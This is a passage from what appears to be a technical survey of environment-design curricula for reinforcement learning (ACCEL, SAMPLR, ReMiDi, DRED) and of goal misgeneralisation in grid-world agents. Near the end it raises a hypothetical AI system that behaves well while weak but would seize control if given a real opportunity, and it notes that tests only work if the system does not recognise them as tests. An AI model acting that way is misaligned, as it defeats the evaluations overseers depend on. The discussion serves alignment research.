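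Finding the scenario once may not be enough to get it into a full buffer. PLR normally plays a new scenario once before deciding whether to keep it, and if value predictions are accurate, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo are both zero until the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds in 1 attempt out of 20, it takes about 6 million new draws to have a 95% chance of recording a success, compared with 300,000 to have the same chance of finding the scenario. Replay is therefore most useful for rare scenarios that the agent can already solve occasionally.

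### Editing stored scenarios with ACCEL

Random sampling starts from nothing each time, so it cannot use a promising scenario to find a better one. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added this ability to robust PLR. Their method, ACCEL, stands for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It usually starts with very simple scenarios, such as empty rooms, and then repeats these steps:

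1. The agent trains on a scenario from the buffer.
2. ACCEL makes a few random changes to that scenario. In a maze, it adds or removes blocks or moves the goal.
3. The agent plays the edited version without learning from it.
4. ACCEL estimates regret from this episode and stores the edited version if its score is high enough.

A stored scenario can go through dozens of rounds of editing. An empty room may gain a few walls, then a corridor, then a dead end as the agent improves. ACCEL relies on similar scenarios having similar regret, so editing a useful scenario often produces another useful one.

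ACCEL's evolutionary approach comes from POET, which mutates terrains for a simulated two-legged walker and keeps those in which an agent's return is between 50 and 300. POET trains a population of agents, each specialised for one terrain. ACCEL selects scenarios by estimated regret instead of a fixed range of returns, and trains one agent on everything in the buffer.

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared the methods on mazes after 20,000 policy updates. ACCEL's agents solved an average of 90% of attempts on 12 types of test maze, compared with 71% for robust PLR and 62% for domain randomisation. On 51-by-51 mazes, which were too large for the 15-by-15 training grid, ACCEL's agents solved 53% of attempts and robust PLR's solved 25%. No method exceeded 8% on 101-by-101 mazes.

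ACCEL did less well in later maze experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, and robust PLR slightly outperformed it in those by Cho and colleagues. The settings differed, so these experiments don't show that the original result was wrong, but ACCEL's lead in mazes seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

The walker gave a clearer result. Eight numbers described the terrain, including the height of stumps, the width of pits and the roughness of the ground. These were the average returns on six test terrains:

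| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | −3 |
| Domain randomisation | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random terrain | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy terrain | 203 |

Hard terrain is common in this space. Parker-Holder and colleagues use POET's definition of "extremely challenging", which requires stumps of at least 2.4, pits of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5, on scales that go up to 5, 10 and 10. If each value is drawn uniformly and independently, about one terrain in nine meets all three conditions. Random sampling rarely produces terrain that suits an agent early in training. Agents that face too much hard terrain may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. Starting with easy terrain and editing it gradually solves this problem, which explains why the starting point mattered so much here.

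The comparison with POET is less conclusive. ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many simulation steps as POET, and its buffer filled with increasingly difficult terrain. But on six of the hardest types of terrain that POET had produced and solved, ACCEL's agents succeeded in only 0% to 12% of attempts. POET's agents had an easier task, because each had to solve one fixed terrain, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random version every time.

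### How the choice of edits limits the search

Editing can produce a rare scenario only if each intermediate scenario scores well enough to stay in the buffer. In the walker environment, one edit changes the maximum stump height by 0.2, the maximum pit width by 0.4 or the roughness by up to 0.6. Even a terrain at the top of the easy starting range needs at least 30 edits in the right direction to become extremely challenging: 10 for stumps, 13 for pits and 7 for roughness. Larger edits would reduce the number needed, but each increase in difficulty would be harder for the agent to handle.

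Editing cannot create features that the scenario description leaves out. In one experiment, the terrain description had no settings for stairs, so no sequence of edits could produce them. ACCEL's agents solved only 12% of attempts on stairs, compared with 44% on stumps, 61% on pits and 73% on rough ground. Training on other obstacles prepared them poorly for stairs, although they still did better than robust PLR's agents, which solved 2%.

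Other routes are blocked because an intermediate scenario has a low score. Suppose ACCEL could add keys and locked doors to a maze. If it adds a door across the only path to the goal before it adds a key, the maze becomes unsolvable and its score falls to zero. If it adds the key first, the maze is no harder than before, and ACCEL keeps it only if its score was already high. A single edit that adds both would avoid this problem, but someone has to think of including it.

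Suppose a simulator for a building's heating and cooling controller draws weeks of weather from a model fitted to past records. PLR can replay the hottest week drawn so far, but cannot make it hotter. An editing method could raise the temperature one degree at a time and go beyond the records, but the developer would need to set a limit, or repeated edits could produce impossible weather. The score also matters, because no controller can keep the building comfortable in a severe enough heatwave. True regret stays low there if the controller is already doing nearly as well as the equipment allows, whereas a score based on discomfort alone would lead the method to keep selecting hotter weeks.

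More sophisticated editing does not necessarily help. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a network to choose edits that would raise the estimated regret. After 10,000 updates, agents trained with these edits succeeded in 74% of attempts at the test mazes, compared with 79% for agents trained with random edits. When the same number of new random mazes replaced the edited ones, the success rate was 58%.

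Editing also reduces variety. In a small grid with lava, edited versions of ten original scenarios could make up a large share of the highest-scoring scenarios in the buffer. A larger buffer, with 10% of scenarios newly drawn, was less concentrated and produced better agents. For a developer looking for rare failures, new draws help avoid spending the whole search on variations of a few early finds.

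### Replaying opponents together with environments

In a competitive game, the difficulty of a scenario depends on the opponent as well as the surroundings. One racing opponent might be fast on straight tracks and another on twisting ones. Suppose the agent has the following regret:

| | Straight track | Twisting track |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Opponent B | 0 | 0.8 |

Each track and each opponent has an average regret of 0.4. A method that scores tracks and opponents separately would therefore give them all the same score, even though two of the four pairings are very useful and the other two are useless.

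*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan et al., 2023) extends robust PLR to two-player zero-sum games. It maintains a population of opponents with different skill levels and gives each its own buffer of environments. When the agent plays a newly generated environment against one of these opponents and the estimated regret is high, MAESTRO adds the environment to that opponent's buffer. It can later choose an opponent and replay an environment that is difficult against that particular opponent.

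If there is only one environment, MAESTRO becomes a variant of prioritised fictitious self-play that chooses past opponents by estimated regret instead of the agent's chance of winning. MAESTRO outperformed several strong alternatives in competitive games with discrete and continuous controls. Its theoretical guarantee, like robust PLR's, applies only at a Nash equilibrium.

Rare cases also become harder to find when the search covers pairs of environments and opponents. If an environment makes up 1 in 1,000 draws and is difficult only against one of 20 equally likely opponents, the difficult pair appears in 1 in 20,000 draws.

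### A method that provably converges

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR, ACCEL and MAESTRO apply only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues instead designed NCC, a method for which they could prove that training reaches a certain kind of solution.

NCC simplifies the adversary. Instead of a network that builds scenarios, it is a list of probabilities, y, over a fixed set of N scenarios. Let sᵢ be the agent's regret in scenario i. The adversary maximises

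Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ − α Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ,

and the agent tries to minimise the same quantity. The first sum is the average regret in the scenarios the adversary chooses. The rest is an entropy bonus. Without it, the adversary could put all its probability on the single worst scenario and switch abruptly whenever another became worse.

With the bonus, each policy has exactly one best list of probabilities. Each probability is proportional to exp(sᵢ/α), ignoring the minimum probability that the proof also requires. If three scenarios have regrets of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then α = 0.1 gives them 87%, 12% and 2% of the training. With α = 0.5, the shares are 47%, 32% and 21%. PLR's rank weights with β = 1 would be 55%, 27% and 18%, however large the differences in regret.

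NCC updates the agent slowly and the adversary quickly, so the adversary's probabilities can keep up with changes in the policy. Under the theorem's assumptions, at least one of the policies produced during training is approximately stationary, meaning that no small change to the network would noticeably reduce the maximum the adversary can achieve. The number of updates needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error can require 16 times as many updates.

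The assumptions restrict the guarantee in several ways:

- The set of scenarios is finite and stays the same throughout training.
- Episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy network is smooth, and the policy keeps some randomness in its actions.
- The adversary gives every scenario at least a small probability.
- The score is regret or the negative of the return, so the agent's gain is the adversary's loss. Learnability does not qualify.

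A stationary policy may also be a local optimum that is much worse than the best policy. The guarantee is only that a stationary policy appears at some point in training, so the final policy may not be stationary.

For rare scenarios, the fixed set is the most important restriction. A set of 4,000 random draws has only about a 4% chance of including a scenario that occurs on average once in 100,000 draws. A scenario outside the set has no effect on the training or the guarantee.

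The practical version of NCC drops several of these assumptions because following them made performance worse. It uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and, in most cases, replaces low-scoring scenarios with new random ones. The proof therefore does not apply to the version that produced the main results.

Monette and colleagues tested NCC on grid mazes, XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, with ten training runs per method. In the mazes, where they could calculate the exact regret, NCC with regret did much better than the other methods on the hardest solvable cases. This supports the view that true regret is a good target when it is available. On XLand-Minigrid, NCC did best with learnability, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover. On Craftax, NCC with an extension of learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes beat PLR, but a version of Sampling for Learnability with the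 same score did about equally well.

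## Correcting distortions in the generated training mix

Replay can give a rare scenario thousands of times its natural share of training. The agent may need this extra practice, but the altered mix can also bias its estimates of things it cannot observe, keep it training on scenarios where it cannot improve, or include many scenarios that don't follow real-world patterns.

### False beliefs about hidden facts

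Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that look the same. It earns 1 for choosing the safe door and 0 for choosing the other, and the left door is safe 90% of the time. The best policy is to always go left, which earns 0.9 on average.

An agent that always goes left fails only when the right door is safe. A replay method that favours failures repeats those scenarios, perhaps until they make up half of the training mix. Going left, going right and choosing at random then all earn 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer the left door. If it ends up choosing at random, it will earn 0.5 in the real world instead of 0.9. If the right door is safe in more than half of the mix, the agent learns to go right, which earns only 0.1 in the real world. It then fails when the left door is safe, so replay favours those scenarios and their share of the mix grows again.

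Minimax regret also leads to a coin toss here, because it doesn't depend on the odds, even when the developer knows them. Always going left has a regret of 1 when the right door is safe, while a coin toss has a regret of 0.5 whichever door is safe.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. The value of a policy π after a history τ, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far, is

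V(π | τ) = Σθ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ),

where P(θ | τ) is the probability of each setting θ given that history. Changing how often a setting appears in training changes these probabilities, and so can change which action is best. But if the history reveals the setting, its probability is 1 however often it appears in training. Oversampling then does not change the best action, provided that the curriculum still includes every setting. A developer can therefore oversample steep hills that a robot can see without giving it false beliefs, but not patches of ice that it cannot see.

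### Restoring the true odds with SAMPLR

The simplest remedy is to draw the hidden fact at its true odds and let the UED algorithm choose everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In the two-door task, the left door would be safe in 90% of training scenarios, while the algorithm could still vary the route to the doors.

They tested naive grounding in a game where the agent kicks through locked doors in up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Eating the correct fruit earned a reward of 3 if it was the apple and 10 if it was the banana. The apple was correct in 70% of scenarios, so an agent that reached the last room would average 2.1 by always eating the apple and 3.0 by always eating the banana.

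Robust PLR, which trains only on stored scenarios, kept changing which fruit was usually correct. After 200 million steps, its agents did worse than agents trained with domain randomisation, which averaged about 1.0. With naive grounding, robust PLR could still increase the number of rooms gradually, and its agents solved more complex layouts. In further tests, ordinary robust PLR did the most harm when the true probability of the apple being correct was close to 10/13. The two fruits are equally good choices at that probability, so a small change in the training mix changes which one is better.

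Naive grounding is less useful when the agent needs practice with the rare condition itself. If invisible black ice appears in training only as often as it does on real roads, a car will rarely practise driving on it. SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the algorithm choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. Robust PLR picks a track, which may have much more ice than usual.
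2. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state. It redraws the ice on the track ahead using the true odds, updated for the ice the car has already met.
3. The agent chooses an action and learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator.
4. The drive continues on the original track, so the agent keeps reaching situations that icy roads produce.

Each track in the experiment had its own ice rate, and these rates averaged 1 in 16 under the true odds. After n icy sections and m clear ones, the expected rate on the rest of the track is (1 + n)/(16 + n + m). If 5 of the first 10 sections were icy, the expected rate is 6/26, or 23%. If all 10 were clear, it is 1/26, or 4%. The agent can therefore learn to be careful after meeting ice without assuming that every road is icy.

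Jiang and colleagues then tested the agents on the Formula One circuits from the earlier racing experiments, with ice added. These were the average returns over ten training runs:

| Sections with ice | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds (6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
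| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in ordinary conditions and did better on icy circuits, though no method handled the iciest ones well. At the true odds, only about 1 track in 2,100 has ice on more than 40% of its sections. The scenario space included ice rates this high, but not the shapes of the circuits.

Ordinary robust PLR showed the agent less ice than domain randomisation did, although a method that seeks difficult scenarios might be expected to show it too much and make it overcautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happened because clear tracks allow higher returns, and therefore larger regrets. Developers have to measure the distortion because its direction is hard to guess.

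SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and either the true odds or an estimate of them from samples. In the ice experiment, it had the exact odds and a perfect second simulator, so the results do not show how well it works with estimates. A wrong estimate can lead to a much worse choice. If the developer believes that the left door is safe 90% of the time but the true figure is 20%, an agent that always goes left earns 0.2, less than it would by tossing a coin. For hazards with little or no history, there may be no reliable estimate, and ignoring the odds, as minimax regret does, may be safer.

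A developer can detect this distortion by recording how often each value of a hidden fact appears in training and comparing that with its true odds. Large swings in these frequencies, or in the agent's choices, are a warning sign. For ice, the useful measure is the share of icy sections among those the car drives on, because a car that crashes early never reaches most of the ice. The developer should also test the agent regularly on a fixed set of scenarios drawn at the true odds.

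### Stalled learning from irreducible regret

The two-door task also contains regret that no amount of training can remove. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a policy's average regret over a mix of scenarios has two parts. One is its shortfall compared with the best single policy for that mix, and the other is the irreducible regret that even the best policy has. For an agent that picks a door at random, the two parts are:

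| How often the left door is safe | Average regret | Shortfall | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The total is the same in both rows, but the agent can improve only in the 90% mix, by always going left.

Suppose the scenario space contains 50/50 guesses with an irreducible regret of 0.5, and ordinary mazes where the agent's regret is at most 0.4. A generator that maximises regret will keep choosing the guesses, so the agent never trains on the mazes, where practice could reduce its regret to zero. Minimax regret does not correct this, because the worst-case regret is 0.5 however well the agent does in the mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Restoring the true odds would not help either, because the true odds in this example are 50/50.

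Learnability, which Monette and colleagues describe as the prevailing alternative to regret, does not reliably solve this problem, because a 50/50 guess gets the highest possible score. A guess among 64 options scores only about 0.015, so selecting for learnability would avoid it. Adding novelty to regret, as Teoh and colleagues recommend, may help only partly. A type of guess that the agent has made thousands of times should have low novelty, but its regret would still raise the combined score.

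### How ReMiDi moves past the guesses

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter version of minimax regret, which they call Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. The following procedure defines it:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game, and note which scenarios the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every history that can arise when it plays those scenarios.
3. Remove those scenarios from the adversary's options and solve the game again. The agent can now change its behaviour only in other histories.
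4. Repeat until the adversary has used every scenario.

In the example, after the first round the agent picks between two answers at random in the guessing tasks. The second round removes those tasks, so the adversary has to choose mazes and the agent learns to solve them.

The final policy is still a minimax regret policy. Each round keeps the agent's regret the same in the scenarios already removed and never raises its worst-case regret in the others. However, keeping the agent's behaviour fixed in the removed scenarios can limit later improvement. If a maze begins with the same view as one where the agent has to guess, the agent's first moves are already fixed, even if different moves would work better.

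This procedure does not correct false beliefs. If the left door is safe 90% of the time, the first round still produces a coin toss, and later rounds cannot change it. A developer who knows the odds would need something like SAMPLR as well.

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is an approximate version that uses several buffers. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed period, then starts a new buffer. Before adding a scenario to the new buffer, it checks whether the agent's observations would match those in an earlier scenario. If they match throughout, ReMiDi rejects the new scenario. If they match only at first, the agent learns only from the part after they diverge.

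Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR in several settings, using exact regret wherever they could calculate it:

- **T-shaped mazes.** Half of the random draws were T-shaped mazes where the agent had to guess which way to turn, and the rest were ordinary mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the guesses and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the tests.
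- **Blindfolds.** The generator could hide everything the agent would normally see. Robust PLR trained mostly on blindfolded mazes, and its agents still solved many ordinary test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's did.
- **Levers.** The agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The rewards were ten times as large when the answer was hidden, so random guessing had a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer was visible. Both methods' agents guessed correctly about 1 time in 64 when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents were always correct, while robust PLR's agents failed because they had hardly ever trained on such cases.
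- **Walking robots.** Some scenarios asked a simulated robot to walk despite disturbances, and others asked it to guess an action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. On an undisturbed walking test, ReMiDi did better with all four robot bodies. For example, it scored 257 with a four-legged robot, compared with −50 for robust PLR.

These experiments show that ReMiDi can solve the problem, but they don't show that the problem is common, because Beukman and colleagues deliberately built settings with a lot of irreducible regret. They say that it has not caused major trouble in many earlier benchmarks. This is partly because a single policy can often do well in every scenario, and partly because current regret estimates are too inaccurate to consistently favour scenarios with irreducible regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

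ReMiDi also has to determine whether two histories could come from the same scenario. This is easy in a deterministic maze, but camera noise could make every history in a driving simulator unique. Beukman and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate how likely a history is under the earlier scenarios.

The fixed schedule creates a risk for rare failures because ReMiDi moves to the next buffer without checking that the agent has finished learning. If the agent is still failing a hard but solvable scenario, ReMiDi may treat the failure as final and stop training the agent on that scenario.

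A developer can detect stagnation by tracking which types of scenario the algorithm replays and whether their regret is falling. Training may have stagnated if one group of scenarios dominates replay while its regret stays flat and performance on other scenarios stops improving. To check whether the regret is irreducible, the developer can train a separate agent on that group alone. If that agent also fails to improve, the regret is probably irreducible, although the task may be too hard for the training method.

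### Drift away from plausible scenarios

A generator can also drift into scenarios that its simulator can build but that break real-world patterns. In the cave example, an agent can find the exit by following moss and avoiding lava, but it may stop doing so if the generator places moss and lava without regard to the exit.

The agent cannot see the exit from a distance, so free placement also gives it a false belief about where the exit is likely to be. SAMPLR could correct this belief if the developer could specify how likely every cave is, but usually the developer has only a collection of examples. *DRED* (data-regularised environment design; Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) uses such a collection to guide the generator.

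Training only on the examples has the opposite problem, because the agent may memorise them. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen video game, then used a simple classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal activity. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Agents whose internal activity revealed more about the level tended to have a larger gap between their training and test scores.

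DRED aims to add variety without losing the patterns in the examples:

1. It trains a variational autoencoder on the examples. This is a neural network that compresses each scenario into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the scenario from that list.
2. It takes two examples, picks points between their compressed forms and turns those points into new scenarios.
3. The agent plays the new scenarios without learning from them. DRED stores those with high scores, provided that the agent has solved them at least once.
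4. The agent trains mostly on the original examples at first, and DRED gradually gives the generated scenarios a larger share.

Garcin and colleagues tested DRED on caves that followed the moss and lava pattern, starting from 512 examples. On 2,048 new caves from the same distribution, its agents earned about 1.2 times the return of agents trained with the next best method. DRED's lead was larger on two harder tests. On 448 unusual caves that the example distribution would almost never produce, its agents solved about twice as many as those trained with the next best method, domain randomisation. On caves with nine times the area of those in training, they solved about three times as many as agents trained with the next best method.

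ACCEL, which edits stored scenarios, drifted quickly even when it started from the 512 examples. A version of DRED that used ACCEL's edits but kept the gradual schedule did much better, though not as well as DRED with its autoencoder. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training mainly on realistic scenarios at the start.

This approach makes unforeseen scenarios harder to reach. Even the unusual test caves kept the moss and lava pattern, so the results do not show how DRED's agents would behave in a real cave where the pattern was reversed. They might search confidently in the wrong direction. A feature that appears in 1 out of 1,000 real scenarios also has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 512 examples. Requiring the agent to solve each new scenario at least once also excludes some that are hard but solvable.

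One compromise is to train mostly with DRED and test with an unrestricted generator. A person could then decide which failures are plausible and add those to the examples.

Garcin and colleagues propose a measure of drift called the ShiftGap, which is the agent's average return on the current training mix minus its average return on the original examples:

ShiftGap = Σᵢ P(i)Vᵢ − (1/|L|) Σᵢ∈L Vᵢ,

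where P(i) is the share of training from scenario i, Vᵢ is the agent's return there and L is the set of original examples. If the agent averages 0.8 on the training mix but 0.5 on the examples, the ShiftGap is 0.3, a sign that its training is not carrying over to realistic scenarios.

A small ShiftGap does not rule out drift. If the training mix is harder than the examples, an agent might score 0.4 on the mix and 0.5 on the examples, for a ShiftGap of −0.1, even though it could have reached 0.8 on the examples with better training. The developer should also track the return on real scenarios kept out of training, and check whether known patterns, such as the distance between moss and the exit, still hold in the generated ones.

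There appear to be no tests of SAMPLR, ReMiDi or DRED from 2025 or 2026. Cho and colleagues compared TRACED with methods including domain randomisation, ACCEL and CENIE, and Mead and colleagues compared their regret estimate with other scoring methods, but neither group tested SAMPLR, ReMiDi or DRED. The available evidence for each remedy therefore comes from the researchers who proposed it, mostly in environments they designed or modified to show the problem.

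## Teaching the intended goal when telling scenarios are rare

Even an agent that can see everything it needs may learn the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse trains to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn almost the same reward, so the mouse could learn either. If it learns to go to the corner, it will navigate new mazes skilfully but head for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

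"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in most training scenarios. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent capably pursues a proxy goal in situations where that goal differs from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with agents trained on simple video games. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier distinguished benign failures, where an agent is incapable in a new situation, from malign ones, where it capably pursues the wrong objective. Training that improves only capability can make a malign failure worse, because an agent that navigates better reaches the wrong place more reliably.

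### Distinguishing scenarios

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether UED can teach the intended goal when only a few scenarios distinguish it from a proxy goal. They call a scenario distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than some constant C. A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one.

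When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so training there never discourages the proxy goal of reaching the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets no reward. If walls seal off the cheese, wherever it is, no policy gets any reward, so the mouse learns nothing about its goal.

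### Why a high average return permits the proxy goal

Domain randomisation trains a policy to maximise average return, but in practice training stops somewhat short of the maximum. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, let α be the share of distinguishing scenarios in training, and let ε be the remaining shortfall in average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy within that shortfall pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

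If α = 0.1% and ε = 1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99.9% of mazes and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss is at most 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 that training tolerates. If every maze it meets after training is distinguishing, it could get no reward.

If the figures are swapped, so that α = 1% and ε = 0.1%, a mouse that earns nothing in every distinguishing maze falls short by 0.01 on average, ten times the tolerated shortfall. Training this accurate rules that mouse out, but it could still produce one that ignores the cheese in one distinguishing maze out of ten.

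The theorem shows only that a proxy-seeking policy can count as nearly optimal. Whether training produces such a policy depends on what the network learns most easily.

### Why minimax regret does not

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret close to 1 in any distinguishing maze where the cheese is a short walk away. Minimax regret depends only on the largest regret, so it doesn't matter whether such mazes are 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

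A policy's average regret under any distribution of scenarios cannot exceed its worst-case regret. If the agent observes the whole scenario, a single policy can be optimal in every scenario, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has an average return within ε of the best under any distribution of scenarios it meets in use. Conversely, any policy that is within ε of the best under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

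However, a 1% error is much harder to achieve in the worst case than on average. A policy that fails completely in one scenario out of 100 can still have an average shortfall of 1%, but a worst-case regret of 1% rules out any such failure. The theorem therefore describes what successful training would achieve, but gives little indication of how hard that training is. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the generator's scenarios fall short of the highest regret.

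Hidden information weakens the guarantee further because it adds irreducible regret. If the scenario space contains 50/50 guesses, the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 0.5 + ε even in mazes that require no guessing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest correcting this with a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

Training against the lowest return does not help. When low return replaced regret in the replay and editing methods, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes for most training distributions. The agents did not learn to perform well even in ordinary mazes.

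### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three small worlds in which the agent sees the entire grid:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training scenario | Distinguishing scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese placed at random |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
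| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in the usual training scenarios, so an agent that collects keys for their own sake does nearly as well as one that collects them only to open chests. When there are ten keys and three chests, the key-collecting agent takes long detours for keys it will never use. The split between the two types of scenario is only approximate in this environment, because how well a scenario distinguishes the two agents also depends on where the objects are.

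The researchers varied the share of distinguishing scenarios from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison. They trained agents with domain randomisation, with robust PLR, which replays high-regret scenarios, and with ACCEL, which also edits them. For the last two methods they tried two ways of calculating regret:

- **Estimated regret** is the highest return that any episode in the scenario has ever produced, minus the current policy's average return there. It needs no special knowledge of the world.
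- **Exact regret** replaces the highest recorded return with the true best, which a search program computes. In the mazes, the program finds the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

They then tested every agent on 256 distinguishing scenarios and checked that the agents that failed had learned a proxy goal rather than failed to learn. Those agents did well in ordinary scenarios, but in distinguishing ones went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys.

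### How rare is too rare

Agents trained with domain randomisation misgeneralised in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until distinguishing scenarios made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

The UED methods usually learned the intended goal at lower shares of telling scenarios. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them did so at 1%, and some did at even lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Robust PLR with estimated regret was the least reliable combination overall.

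The training settings help explain why editing matters when distinguishing mazes are this rare. In 200 million steps, domain randomisation draws about 1.6 million mazes, so at a rate of 1 in 100,000, only about 16 are distinguishing. Robust PLR draws about twice as many new mazes and can replay the 30 or so distinguishing ones if its regret estimate identifies them. ACCEL can also edit each one into many variations, by moving the walls and the mouse's starting position, until such mazes fill much of its buffer.

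When ACCEL relied on estimated regret in Keys and Chests, its flexibility became a disadvantage, and it did worse than domain randomisation. The agent can open at most three chests in either type of scenario, but an untrained agent often opens one by chance when there are ten chests and seldom does when there are three. The highest recorded return, and therefore the estimated regret, stays low in the three-chest scenarios, which are the distinguishing ones. ACCEL then fills its buffer with variations of the ten-chest scenarios instead of those that would have corrected the agent's goal. Maximum Monte Carlo shares this weakness.

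Longer training is an alternative to better scenarios, since it also reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most UED methods achieved within 200 million. UED took about twice as long per training step, but this added far less time than extending training to 1.5 billion steps.

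The thresholds have limited meaning outside this setup because the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the proxy goal easier to learn. With a single copy of each, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even when distinguishing scenarios made up a small share of training. The 1% figure therefore reflects how prominent the proxy is in the agent's observations as well as how rare the distinguishing scenarios are.

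Average performance also doesn't show where an agent fails. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, some agents that usually found it still failed at certain positions.

### When training contains no distinguishing scenarios

When the share of distinguishing scenarios is zero, replay has none to repeat, and ACCEL can help only if its edits can create them. In the main experiments, its edits never moved the cheese independently of the corner or the dish, and never changed the number of keys and chests, so ACCEL could copy a distinguishing scenario but not create one.

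Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried other sets of edits. One set could move the cheese, but put it in its usual place as often as the original training distribution did. This worked less well than the original edits because almost every edit to a distinguishing maze turned it into an ordinary one. Another set placed the cheese at random, or made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. With those edits and either regret calculation, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing scenarios even when the training distribution contained none.

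The developer has to let the generator change whatever separates the intended goal from the proxy goal, but does not have to guess what the proxy goal is. For example, a developer who never thought of moving the cheese would get no protection from ACCEL when the share of telling scenarios is zero.

The distinguishing scenarios used in training may not have to cover every case. In a further experiment, the rare distinguishing training mazes had cheese only in a small region around the corner, and the researchers then tested the agents in mazes with cheese anywhere. Some agents trained with UED still found it. Agents trained with domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the region.

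### The two assumptions

The approach assumes that a developer can train the agent in scenarios that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and that the reward is correct in those scenarios. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy in a grid world, where a developer can move the cheese by changing two numbers and use a line of code to check whether the mouse has reached it.

The first assumption fails when the distinguishing scenario is too dangerous to create. Suppose an AI system behaves well while it has little power but would behave differently if it could take control of something important. The distinguishing scenario is a real opportunity to take control, which nobody can safely provide for training. A simulated opportunity can substitute for a real one only if the system does not recognise it as a test.

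The second fails when the reward has the same flaw as the agent. Suppose the mouse's reward comes from a network that was trained on pictures of mice eating in corners and learned to recognise corners. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the cheese earns nothing and appears to have high regret. A UED algorithm would replay such mazes until it had trained the mouse to ignore the cheese.

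Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They point to methods in which an agent asks an expert when a situation is unfamiliar, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare scenarios instead of trusting the reward.

### Training against human attackers

Researchers working on advanced AI have treated the same problem as one of worst-case performance. In a 2018 blog post, Christiano argued that good average behaviour is not enough if a single malign failure could be catastrophic. He discussed adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a system fail and the developer trains the system on them. He also discussed interpretability and formal verification.

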